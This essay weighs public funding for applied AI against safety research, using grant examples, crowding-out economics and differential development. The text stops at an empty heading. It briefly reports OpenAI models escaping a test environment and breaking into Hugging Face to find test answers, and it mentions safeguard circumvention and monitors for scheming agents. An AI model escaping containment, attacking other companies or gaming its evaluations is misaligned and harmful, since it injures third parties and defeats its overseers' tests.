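# Public AI research: economic applications or safety first?

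## The choice facing public funders of AI research

Governments have paid for research on artificial intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, mostly through university grants and defence contracts. Some of the money now goes to making AI more useful, by building better systems and using them in hospitals, laboratories and public offices, and some goes to preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. Money, computing power and trained researchers are scarce, so ministers and research councils have to decide how much each purpose gets. People disagree about which should come first, and about whether the two compete at all, since a safer system may also be more useful.

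### What the terms cover

Capability research enables AI systems to do more things or do them better. A large American example is the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project (OMAI), to which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contributed $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, uses the money to build models whose data, methods and inner workings anyone can inspect. NSF funded the project because powerful models had become too expensive for university budgets. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the project's computing cluster was running and its researchers had built a language model that matched earlier ones, in some cases with about half the training data.

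Applied AI research uses AI for an economic, scientific or social task. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), the British government announced £11 million for EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening. The researchers test existing tools on a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Under the protocol in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), they randomly assign each clinic day one of three methods: two human experts read every image, as they do now; AI replaces the second reader; or AI sorts the images first, and only the riskier ones go to two readers. The researchers will count an AI method as a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. They will accept at most two more women per 1,000 being called back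 for further tests.

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has a grant to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, which means covertly working towards aims of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the grant in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Public money pays for safety work too. Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets all come to depend on AI.

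Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes a grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that a system without goals of its own will be less likely to deceive.

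Assurance means testing and evidence that let a user or regulator judge whether a system is fit for a given use. The American health research agency ARPA-H pays Raytheon BBN Technologies to develop a process for evaluating medical chatbots that deal directly with patients, according to its *Project Awardees*. Regulators want such evidence to keep out bad products, but hospitals also want it so they can buy good ones with confidence, which is why applied projects include assurance work. The EDITH team, for instance, will compare the accuracy of different companies' tools by age, ethnicity and breast density, and work out how to monitor them after a national rollout.

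### Projects that belong to both sides

A medical AI model that once read images well can begin to make mistakes when a hospital changes its scanners or its patients change. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* programme aims to develop tools that detect and correct this decline. ARPA-H justifies the programme by saying that no clinical AI model is regularly tested while in use, so the main safeguard is a doctor's sense that something is wrong. Preventing misdiagnosis by faulty AI is safety research in the ordinary sense. It is also product improvement, and ARPA-H promised "peak performance" for medical tools when it launched the programme. ARPA-H wants the tools to make corrections without human oversight, which saves staff time but also removes a person who might have noticed a bad correction. The programme's independent verification covers the researchers' progress, not every later correction in a hospital.

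ARPA-H hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the outside evaluator for ADVOCATE, a programme to build a clinical AI for heart patients. Classifying all of ADVOCATE as applied research would overlook the assurance work within it.

Pathogen detection is harder still to classify. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on genetic sequences from wastewater so that it could flag unusual ones, which may be the first sign of an outbreak. This looks like applied research in public health, but the Frontier Model Forum's list of safety grants includes one to the California Institute of Technology for AI that detects biological threats. Detection is relevant to AI safety because someone might misuse AI to help design a pathogen, and catching it early would limit the damage. The same software could be used against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so the label depends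 on which threat the funder had in mind.

A model that has learned the patterns of genomes might also help someone design one. The METAGENE-1 team judged this risk minimal because they had built the model for "detection, not design", and they released it openly. They committed to a thorough evaluation before openly releasing more capable successors. A single project may therefore count as applied research, as protection against misuse, and as a possible source of misuse.

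### How the question arose

At first, prominent researchers asked for both goals together. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), observed that the field had so far worked mostly on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". It called for continued research on making AI more capable and more research on making it robust and beneficial. More than 11,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the founders of DeepMind, and the head of Nvidia, Jen-Hsun Huang. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Elon Musk, who also signed, soon gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's aims.

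A companion paper of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), laid out the programme and put AI's economic impact at the top of the list. This meant forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, policies for people who lose work, and better economic measures than GDP per head. That is research about the economy, which is rather different from a project like EDITH. Law and ethics came next, followed by the computer science of robust systems, which the paper divided into verification (does the system meet its formal specification?), validity (was it the right specification?), security, and control. Its example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can repeatedly empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt.

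For the longer term, Russell and colleagues drew an analogy with home insurance. People insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire likely, because the chance is not negligible. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks likewise justifies a modest investment in making it robust. The argument is sound, but it supports only spending something, and they gave no rule for dividing a budget among their priorities.

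*Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) discusses a related dispute, between work on present harms such as biased algorithms and work on the risks of advanced AI. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked which resources the two camps were competing for. Funding looked like "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", since donors who worried about advanced AI were unlikely to have paid for the other work. That may well have been true of private donors in 2018, but a research council with a fixed settlement from the treasury can spend more on one programme only by spending less on another.

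Governments began serious work on AI safety in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American governments announced the first state safety institutes. In 2025 both governments shifted their focus towards growth and adoption. Britain published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The White House published an AI Action Plan aimed at American leadership in July. The shift was incomplete, since the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the fund behind LawZero's grant, that same month.

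Some who had asked for both goals later took a stricter position. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and controlling AI again became a central concern in the debate.

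### What a public funder controls

Grants are the most familiar instrument. The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants can fund researchers whom the state could never hire, but they are also easy to discontinue. After the first round, the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An institute takes longer to set up but keeps its expertise in house. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, which an ordinary university grant does not provide.

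Shared computing power matters more than it once did, for the reason NSF gave in the case of OMAI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, plans to spend up to £250 million on cloud computing for researchers and £36 million on a supercomputer at Cambridge. Whoever allocates time on these machines decides whether it goes to drug discovery or to finding faults in AI models. Data can also serve either purpose. UKRI is investing in secure environments where researchers can work on sensitive records, and the EDITH team intends to share anonymised mammograms on request. A company could use those images to build a better detector, and an auditor could use them to look for cases where it fails.

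A prize pays only for success, so judges must be able to tell whether an entrant has succeeded. They could in 2005, when the American defence agency DARPA offered $2 million for the driverless car that completed a desert course fastest. It is much harder to write the rules of a prize for a system that will never deceive its users.

Purchasing gives the state a different kind of influence, since health services and ministries are very large customers. A public buyer can refuse any tool without evidence of how it performs for each group of patients. In a text published by the UK Parliament, the British government committed to tracking reform of its "commercial, funding and assurance arrangements". Funders can also attach similar conditions to grants. UKRI plans to give the AI projects it supports tools and training for responsible development, and to make them compulsory where appropriate,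 so applied budgets can fund some safety work.

### The next pound

Whether the next pound should go to making AI useful or making it safe depends on how much good it would do in each field, rather than on which field matters more overall. Economists call what one more unit of spending achieves its marginal value, and the better choice can change as money moves. A country may hold that cancer matters more than road accidents and still do more good by spending its next million on crash barriers, if cancer research already has ample money and a dangerous road has no barriers. A funder who wants the most good from a budget will shift spending until the last pound achieves as much in one field as in the other, which seldom means giving everything to either.

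A little algebra helps here. Let *b* be the direct benefit of one more pound's worth of research, *c* the share of the public pound that merely replaces private money (economists call this crowding out), and *s* the side effect on the other goal, positive if the research helps it and negative if it hinders. The public pound is then worth roughly

(1 − *c*) × (*b* + *s*),

leaving aside whatever good a company does with the money it saves. Suppose, with invented figures and no side effects, that a pound of applied research brings £3 of benefit but four-fifths of it replaces company spending, while a pound of safety research brings £1.50 and replaces only a fifth. The applied pound is worth 60p and the safety pound £1.20. If companies would have covered only half of the applied work, its value rises to £1.50 and the order reverses.

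The value of *b* depends on how much others already spend. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. One new public programme can change a field of that size. Whether a second would do as much depends on the supply of good proposals. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 rejected at the last stage may have been nearly as good as those funded, or much worse.

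The value of each variable in the formula is disputed. *c* depends on what companies would fund anyway. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because it is a public good, something others can use without paying and without using it up. A company that makes its systems safer bears the cost but shares the benefit with the public and its rivals. Companies do pay for some of this work, though, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The same argument can also support public funding for other AI research, such as Ai2's open models, which anyone may use.

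The size and timing of the stakes determine *b*. The EDITH investigators can state the gain they hope for in cancers found per thousand women, and they have a date for counting them. The gravest harms that concern safety researchers may never happen, but might be impossible to undo if they did. Timing matters as much as size, because safety research that arrives after the systems it was meant for has lost much of its value, while very early research may concern systems that nobody ends up building. The UK AI Security Institute cites a version of this worry as a reason for its fund, namely that methods that work on current models may fail on future ones.

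The last dispute, over *s*, is whether work on one goal advances or hinders the other. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability entanglement" to describe how some safety measures may advance capabilities, and others may need advanced capabilities before anyone can apply them. For example, the Alignment Project has given a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make the results of training easier to predict and to steer towards safer outcomes. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, a safety grant will have produced a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability as a by-product. A cost in the other direction,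 where a developer gives up performance, money or time to make a system safer, is called an alignment tax.

Spending on capabilities can help safety in turn. A former Oxford researcher quoted on Ai2's own site says its open models made work on bias and trustworthiness possible, because outsiders can examine how the models were developed. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a way to remove that barrier. If he is right, part of the alignment budget is also spending on growth. But the budget has to be justified by the harm it prevents if people adopt AI whether or not they trust it.

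## What companies would fund without public money

A company pays for research when it expects to earn back more than it spends, so it tends to neglect research that mostly benefits others. Safety research has this problem both because rivals can use a published finding without paying for it and because much of the harm the finding prevents would have fallen on the public. Some applied research has a similar problem because the people it would help are too few or too poor to be a profitable market. Where companies hold back for these reasons, a public grant should replace little private money, and *c* in the formula above should be small.

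### Why companies may spend too little on safety

Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety as a public good, and a published safety finding fits that description. An unpublished one is closer to a club good, such as an academic journal, which any number of people can read but whose publisher can exclude those who don't pay. A laboratory that keeps a good technique to itself can sell a better product than its rivals, so companies may do a fair amount of safety research but publish too little of it.

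Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety finding costs 30 to produce and is worth 10 to each of five firms. It is worth 50 in total, but no firm will fund it alone, because that firm would lose 20. If all five split the cost, each would pay 6 and gain 4. But if one firm stays out and the other four go ahead, it gains the full 10, while they pay 7.50 each and gain 2.50. Every firm would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out. If three do, the research won't happen, because the remaining two would each have to pay 15 for a finding worth 10 to them. A government can solve this problem by paying the 30 and publishing the result.

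A large enough firm may fund research alone even when its competitors also benefit. If a finding is worth more to one firm than the research costs, that firm would pay for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for powerful states in this position. The biggest AI laboratories may sometimes be in it too, which weakens the case for public money in any area where a single company has a lot to lose.

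However, companies don't count the public's losses when they decide what safety work is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $8 million, and going without it exposes the company to expected losses of $5 million and the public to expected losses of $20 million. The company saves $3 million by leaving the safeguard out, but society as a whole loses $17 million. Economists call the public's loss an externality, and it arises whether or not anyone publishes their research. Courts can reduce the problem by making companies pay for the damage they cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at preventing the largest disasters.

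Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its own risks when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had written little about the risks to everybody else. The imbalance reflects whose losses a company normally has to account for, and it is no sign of bad faith, since a prospectus exists to warn investors. Anthropic is freer than most companies to consider other people because, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

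That gives the directors legal room to spend money on the public's behalf, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to those that carried on, which is the five-firm problem with much larger sums. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

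### What another billion dollars would add

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Another $1 billion of public money would add about 0.35 per cent to that. The same sum would be about 80 times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the grant supporting Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, at $36 million, so $1 billion would cover nearly 28 grants of that size.

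The 0.35 per cent is misleading, because most of the $285.9 billion does not fund research. Companies raised this money through venture capital and similar deals, and OpenAI's $40 billion round makes up about a seventh of it. Much of it goes on data centres and on building and selling products. The largest category of private investment worldwide, at $143.2 billion, combines research with infrastructure, models and governance, so Stanford HAI's data don't show how much went to research. The $285.9 billion also excludes whatever Google and other large companies spend on research from their own revenue.

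Figures for American business as a whole give some idea of how small the research share might be. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a report from NSF's statistical arm, NCSES, shows that companies spent 79 per cent of the 2023 total on development, the use of existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. They spent 15 per cent on applied research and only 6 per cent on basic research, which has no immediate commercial use in view.

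The leading AI laboratories may be unusual, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. A billion dollars of public money would have equaled a fifth of that spending. Budgets have since grown, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026. On any of these comparisons, a billion dollars would add proportionally far less to capability research than to alignment research, but the contrast is less extreme than in the headline percentage.

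Public spending on applied research should be compared with private spending on the same use. Stanford HAI estimates that investors worldwide put about $11.8 billion into AI companies in medicine and healthcare in 2025, but only $1.4 billion into those in educational technology. Spending $1 billion of public money on AI in schools would equal about 70 per cent of the private investment in educational technology. The argument that public money is too small to matter beside private investment is therefore a reason against subsidising AI in general, but hardly a reason against subsidising a neglected use of it.

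The safety side of the comparison is also less reliable than it looks. It leaves out what the laboratories spend on their own safety teams, and philanthropy may soon grow. Stan reported that another $40 billion a year in giving depended on AI companies listing on the stock market, and Anthropic listed in November. If a tenth of that money went to safety research, $1 billion of public money would equal only a quarter of the new giving, though it would have been many times what philanthropists gave before.

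### Uses that markets neglect

In April 2025 the White House asked the public what its next plan for AI research should contain. The Federal Register notice (2025) listed AI for government services among the possible subjects, along with cybersecurity work beyond commercial uses. *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes growth through technology, argued that the existing plan had the wrong aim. Many of its nine strategies, ITIF said, were concerned with reducing risk, as if benefits would follow once the dangers were dealt with. ITIF objected that "making AI safer does not guarantee it will be usable, scalable, or adopted", and wanted all nine rewritten around getting value from AI.

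ITIF is right that safety is not sufficient. A diagnostic tool that never gives dangerous advice is still useless to a clinic if it can't read the clinic's records. But one of ITIF's main examples is hard to tell apart from safety research. The American veterans' health service was piloting Pingoo AI, which looks up documents before answering diabetic patients' questions. Engineers can make such a tool more reliable in many ways, such as improving document retrieval, filtering out invented statements, or adding warnings when the tool is unsure. ITIF complained that hardly any research shows which of these matters most in practice. Research that answered this question would count as assurance, and a safety funder could pay for it within its remit.

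ITIF's case is stronger on data. It pointed out that in education, infrastructure and public health, the records needed for a reliable AI system often don't exist in usable form, and it asked for research on collecting them, "especially in commercially neglected areas". For rare diseases, for example, a company can generate artificial patient records to make up for the shortage of real ones, but a model tends to reproduce the most common patterns in its training data and miss unusual cases. Early studies found that artificial records improved diagnosis for under-represented groups only when the records were of high quality and closely matched real patients. Few companies will pay to solve this problem for a disease with a few hundred patients. A shared dataset is also a public good, like a published safety finding, because the collector bears the whole cost and everyone can train on the result.

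Hugging Face's *Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* added pandemic response and climate modelling to the list of neglected uses, because neither promises a quick profit. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, also asked the government to fund open scientific models, and would presumably gain from hosting more of them. Its argument about neglected uses still holds, because nobody can sell a better flood forecast to every household that would benefit, and a supplier may not find it worthwhile to adapt its software for a workshop with ten employees.

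Some economists would go further and argue that companies neglect nearly all applications to some degree. In a study described by Stanford HAI, American users said how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $125 by March 2026, or $172 billion a year across the country, far more than companies earned from these products. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier estimated that innovators keep only about 3 per cent of the total benefit from major technologies. Companies still built the chatbots, because a small share of an enormous benefit was enough to justify the cost. A large benefit that companies can't collect is a reason for public money only where the part they could collect wouldn't cover the cost of the research, as with the rare disease.

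Underinvestment by companies cannot by itself decide between the two goals. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that companies underinvest for the same reasons both in research that might open up entirely new applications and in security, privacy and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model.

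The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy, called private capital essential but insufficient in its own reply to the White House, *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025). It wanted federal money for foundational research, for research that helps government make or carry out policy, and for work that companies have no commercial reason to pursue or publish. This in effect answers ITIF, because the test is whether anyone else will pay, and research on either benefits or risks can pass it. Data on rare conditions would qualify, but ITIF's broader hope of unlocking AI "in every sector that matters" would not, since banks and retailers can buy their own.

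CNAS did not apply its rule strictly. It also wanted more federal investment in AI for biotechnology, including drug discovery, whose commercial importance it acknowledged. Investors put about $10.6 billion into pharmaceutical AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so public money there needs a narrower justification, such as basic biology or data that every drug company can use. Funders should also be wary of asking companies which research needs public money. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported that Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon all requested sustained federal investment, which they would have welcomed whether or not they meant to do the research themselves.

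### The safety work that customers pay for

The obvious objection to the public-good argument is that the laboratories already employ safety researchers and have a commercial reason to. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market will "scare away individual and institutional customers". A bank, for example, will not keep a chatbot that misquotes its interest rates. Training a model to follow instructions, stop inventing facts and refuse embarrassing requests makes it safer and easier to sell, so public money for such work would mostly replace private money.

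Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a sensible distinction between the AI problems companies will pay to fix and those they may neglect. Companies fix failures that hurt their revenue, such as poor customer service or crashes in self-driving cars, because customers complain and courts may hold the maker liable. They are less likely to pay for costly basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities. Protecting AI systems against theft by foreign states may take years of work, and companies may fail to coordinate on it unless a buyer clearly wants it. Failures that arise when many AI agents from different companies interact are another gap, because it may be impossible to say whose fault the damage was. Kraprayoon thought American agencies could start to fill these gaps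 by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research money.

Customers also can't reject a model for being dangerous unless they can see the danger. Brookings cites tests by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to weapons. Stanford HAI notes that DeepSeek's app still became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025. People choosing a free app could hardly have tested it for these risks, and most of them would not be harmed if someone else misused it. The claim that unsafe models drive customers away is more plausible for a hospital that runs its own trials before buying.

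Public testing can make some of this hidden quality visible. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested facial-recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sex, age and race. Buyers can compare the results, so developers benefit from improving their software. Brookings has proposed the same kind of testing for general-purpose AI models. If it worked, a fairly small public budget would lead companies to spend more of their own money on safety.

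*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues more broadly that assurance science is "a collective good" that the market will not supply fast enough. The paper responds to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and the models escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The incident fits the theory of externalities well, since OpenAI ran the test and its models attacked another company.

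ARI says assurance has progressed slowly because competition pushes companies to put capability first and because the research is very hard. Interpretability methods explain at best part of a model's behaviour, and no defence reliably withstands deliberate attacks. Difficulty alone is a weak argument for public funding, because drug companies pay for very difficult research when they can patent the result. Difficulty matters for assurance because the returns are distant and uncertain, and because rivals could copy much of what a company learned.

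AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that ARI wants Congress to pass. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would run prize competitions for interpretability and for adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Judges could score robustness by counting how often attacks succeed, but they have no equally simple test for interpretability.

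### Evidence on crowding out

Nobody has measured how much private safety research a public grant replaces, so the nearest evidence comes from research in general. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (2019), by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the economists used only the changes in public funding that moved with predicted defence research, because governments set defence budgets largely for military reasons. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government research funding for an industry or firm increased private research spending by 5 to 6 per cent, so public money added to private spending rather than replacing it.

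Suppose that in an imaginary industry the government spends 10 on research and companies spend 20. If the government adds 1 (10%) and companies respond by adding between 1 and 1.2 (5–6%), the share *c* in the formula is about −1, and a public pound leads to roughly two pounds of research. In an industry where companies spend less relative to the government, the same percentage increases would add less company money per public pound.

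The result is a reason not to assume that public money for applied AI is wasted. But it is an average, and defence is unusual. NCSES reports that American companies received $32 billion in federal money for research in 2023, of which $19 billion went to aerospace. A company that wins a military research contract can hope to sell the finished aircraft to the same government, so it has good reason to add its own money. Interpretability research has no comparable customer, unless public buyers start to demand it. ARI cites American medical research as another case where public funding raised the number of patents without displacing private investment, but there too companies had a product to sell.

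Moretti and colleagues also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. A government that funds applied AI to gain a national lead may see this as a drawback, but it is an advantage for a funder of safety research, because a foreign laboratory that copies a safety technique makes everyone a little safer.

Trained AI researchers are scarce. If their number cannot grow quickly, new grants will partly bid up their pay or move them from one employer to another. Hiring a medical imaging specialist away from a start-up with a grant may add nothing to the total amount of medical imaging research. But moving someone from capability research to safety research still adds to safety research, though whatever that person would otherwise have built is lost.

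Crowding out also depends on the terms of a grant. Kraprayoon proposed a consortium in which companies would contribute computing power and access to their models in exchange for "government-funded researchers working on their deployment challenges" and full commercial rights to the results. If the companies would otherwise have hired those researchers, public money would pay salaries that the companies would have paid. The arrangement makes sense only if the access is worth those salaries, or if the researchers work on problems that the companies would have left alone.

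### Independence from the laboratories

A company willing to pay for a safety test may still be the wrong body to run it, because it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and a bad result could delay a product on which it has spent billions. Public money that replaces a company's own testing buys the public evidence from someone with no stake in the result, which the company's money could not have bought, even though by the formula it achieves nothing.

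CNAS argued for federal work on evaluation partly because government is neutral, offers continuity and has access to classified information, which examiners may need when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Brookings describes one federal evaluation, published in November 2024, in which the US AI Safety Institute reported that researchers had used publicly available methods to get round the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of Anthropic's rivals could have run the same test, but buyers would have wondered about the rival's motives.

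Philanthropy is less independent of the industry than it appears. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that some of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI. Other money comes from employees of the leading laboratories and from the OpenAI Foundation. Even if these donors never interfere, how much they can give rises and falls with the companies' share prices. Chen asked what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter thought it might not matter much, since safety money would achieve less if AI had stalled. That may be true of research on future systems, but hospitals and banks would still be running the models they had already bought.

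State-funded research still depends on political support and on companies' cooperation. In March 2025, Brookings was urging Congress to make the American institute permanent, so the institute did not yet have the continuity that CNAS valued. It had early access to new models because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to provide it. Researchers who need a company's goodwill to do their work have some reason not to offend it, whoever pays their salaries. Public computing power can reduce this dependence. CNAS wanted the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing to universities and small companies, though only a fraction of what the leading companies have. Academics can use it to study openly released models without a company's permission, but they still need the owner's permission to look inside a closed one.

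## What is at stake, and when the research is needed

Even a funder who knew exactly what companies would pay for would have to judge how much good each kind of research does (*b* in the formula). People who want safety to come first cite the order in which technologies arrive, irreversible harm, and the time research takes. Those who favor applications cite the deaths that slower progress would cause and competition with China.

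### Why the order of discoveries matters

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, because no ban would be watertight.
2. Governments can still change how fast technologies develop, and so which of them comes first.
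3. A dangerous technology does less harm if the defence against it already exists.
4. Governments should therefore slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others.

Suppose a biological weapon will arrive in year 10 and the vaccine against it in year 12. Speeding up all of biology by three years still leaves people unprotected for two years. Speeding up only the vaccine by three years makes it arrive a year before the weapon, even though both are still invented. The argument therefore holds even if advanced AI is inevitable.

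Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, propose a similar policy for government research funding and cite low-emission energy as a precedent. They say funders must be able to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. Since companies pay for most capability research, a research council can more easily speed up protective technologies than slow down dangerous ones.

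Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a wider programme on the idea. Buterin (2023) called the programme d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and *acc* stands for acceleration. He wants technologies that protect people without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software. Many applied projects would qualify, including pathogen detection with models like METAGENE-1.

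A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) conceded that one criticism was compelling, namely that there may be no time to build the defences if AI that matches people at most intellectual work is three years away and superintelligence another three. Governments would then also have to slow the dangerous work. He preferred to do this through legal liability, but if that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. A research council can neither impose liability nor restrict computing power, so the less time there is, the less its grants can achieve by themselves.

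The most serious objection to the whole approach is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspected that few people would now call that protective. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment research speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

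Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as aircraft safety engineering, and suggests that independent evaluators keep re-examining the rest. This is good advice for grant committees. They can be fairly confident that a tool is protective if it addresses a known danger and others can test it, as with a monitor for scheming agents, but they should be less confident if the main reason to think so is that the proposal is labeled "alignment".

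### Harm that nobody can undo

Countries usually learn to control a technology from its accidents. Buterin notes that people cleaned up city smog and let the ozone layer recover only after they had seen the damage. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is futile against them because nobody could learn from the error and try again. If AI might cause harm of that kind, the safeguards have to be ready before the first failure. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues conclude in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024) that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

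Suppose a research programme costs £100 million and a disaster would cost £1 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one in 10,000. Even a large risk doesn't justify paying for research that can't reduce it, and Bengio and colleagues admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. A funder who relied on such sums could also justify almost any project, because if the possible loss is large enough, lowering the risk by one in a million is sufficient, and nobody can check whether a project has done that.

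In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026, Daniel Castro disputes a recent estimate by an Anthropic alignment researcher, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Castro argues that no such figure has an empirical basis, since there is no record of similar events to count. For extinction to happen, he writes, an AI would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with ours, gain resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. He adds that researchers have shown some of these steps, but only in controlled settings.

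The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens that last claim because its victim was a real company, though the agents came nowhere near completing the chain. Castro is right that nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. But he still wants governments and companies to study alignment, interpretability and containment, because the uncertainty remains. He disagrees with Bengio's group much more about slowing AI down than about funding safety research.

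### Whether early safety research still applies later

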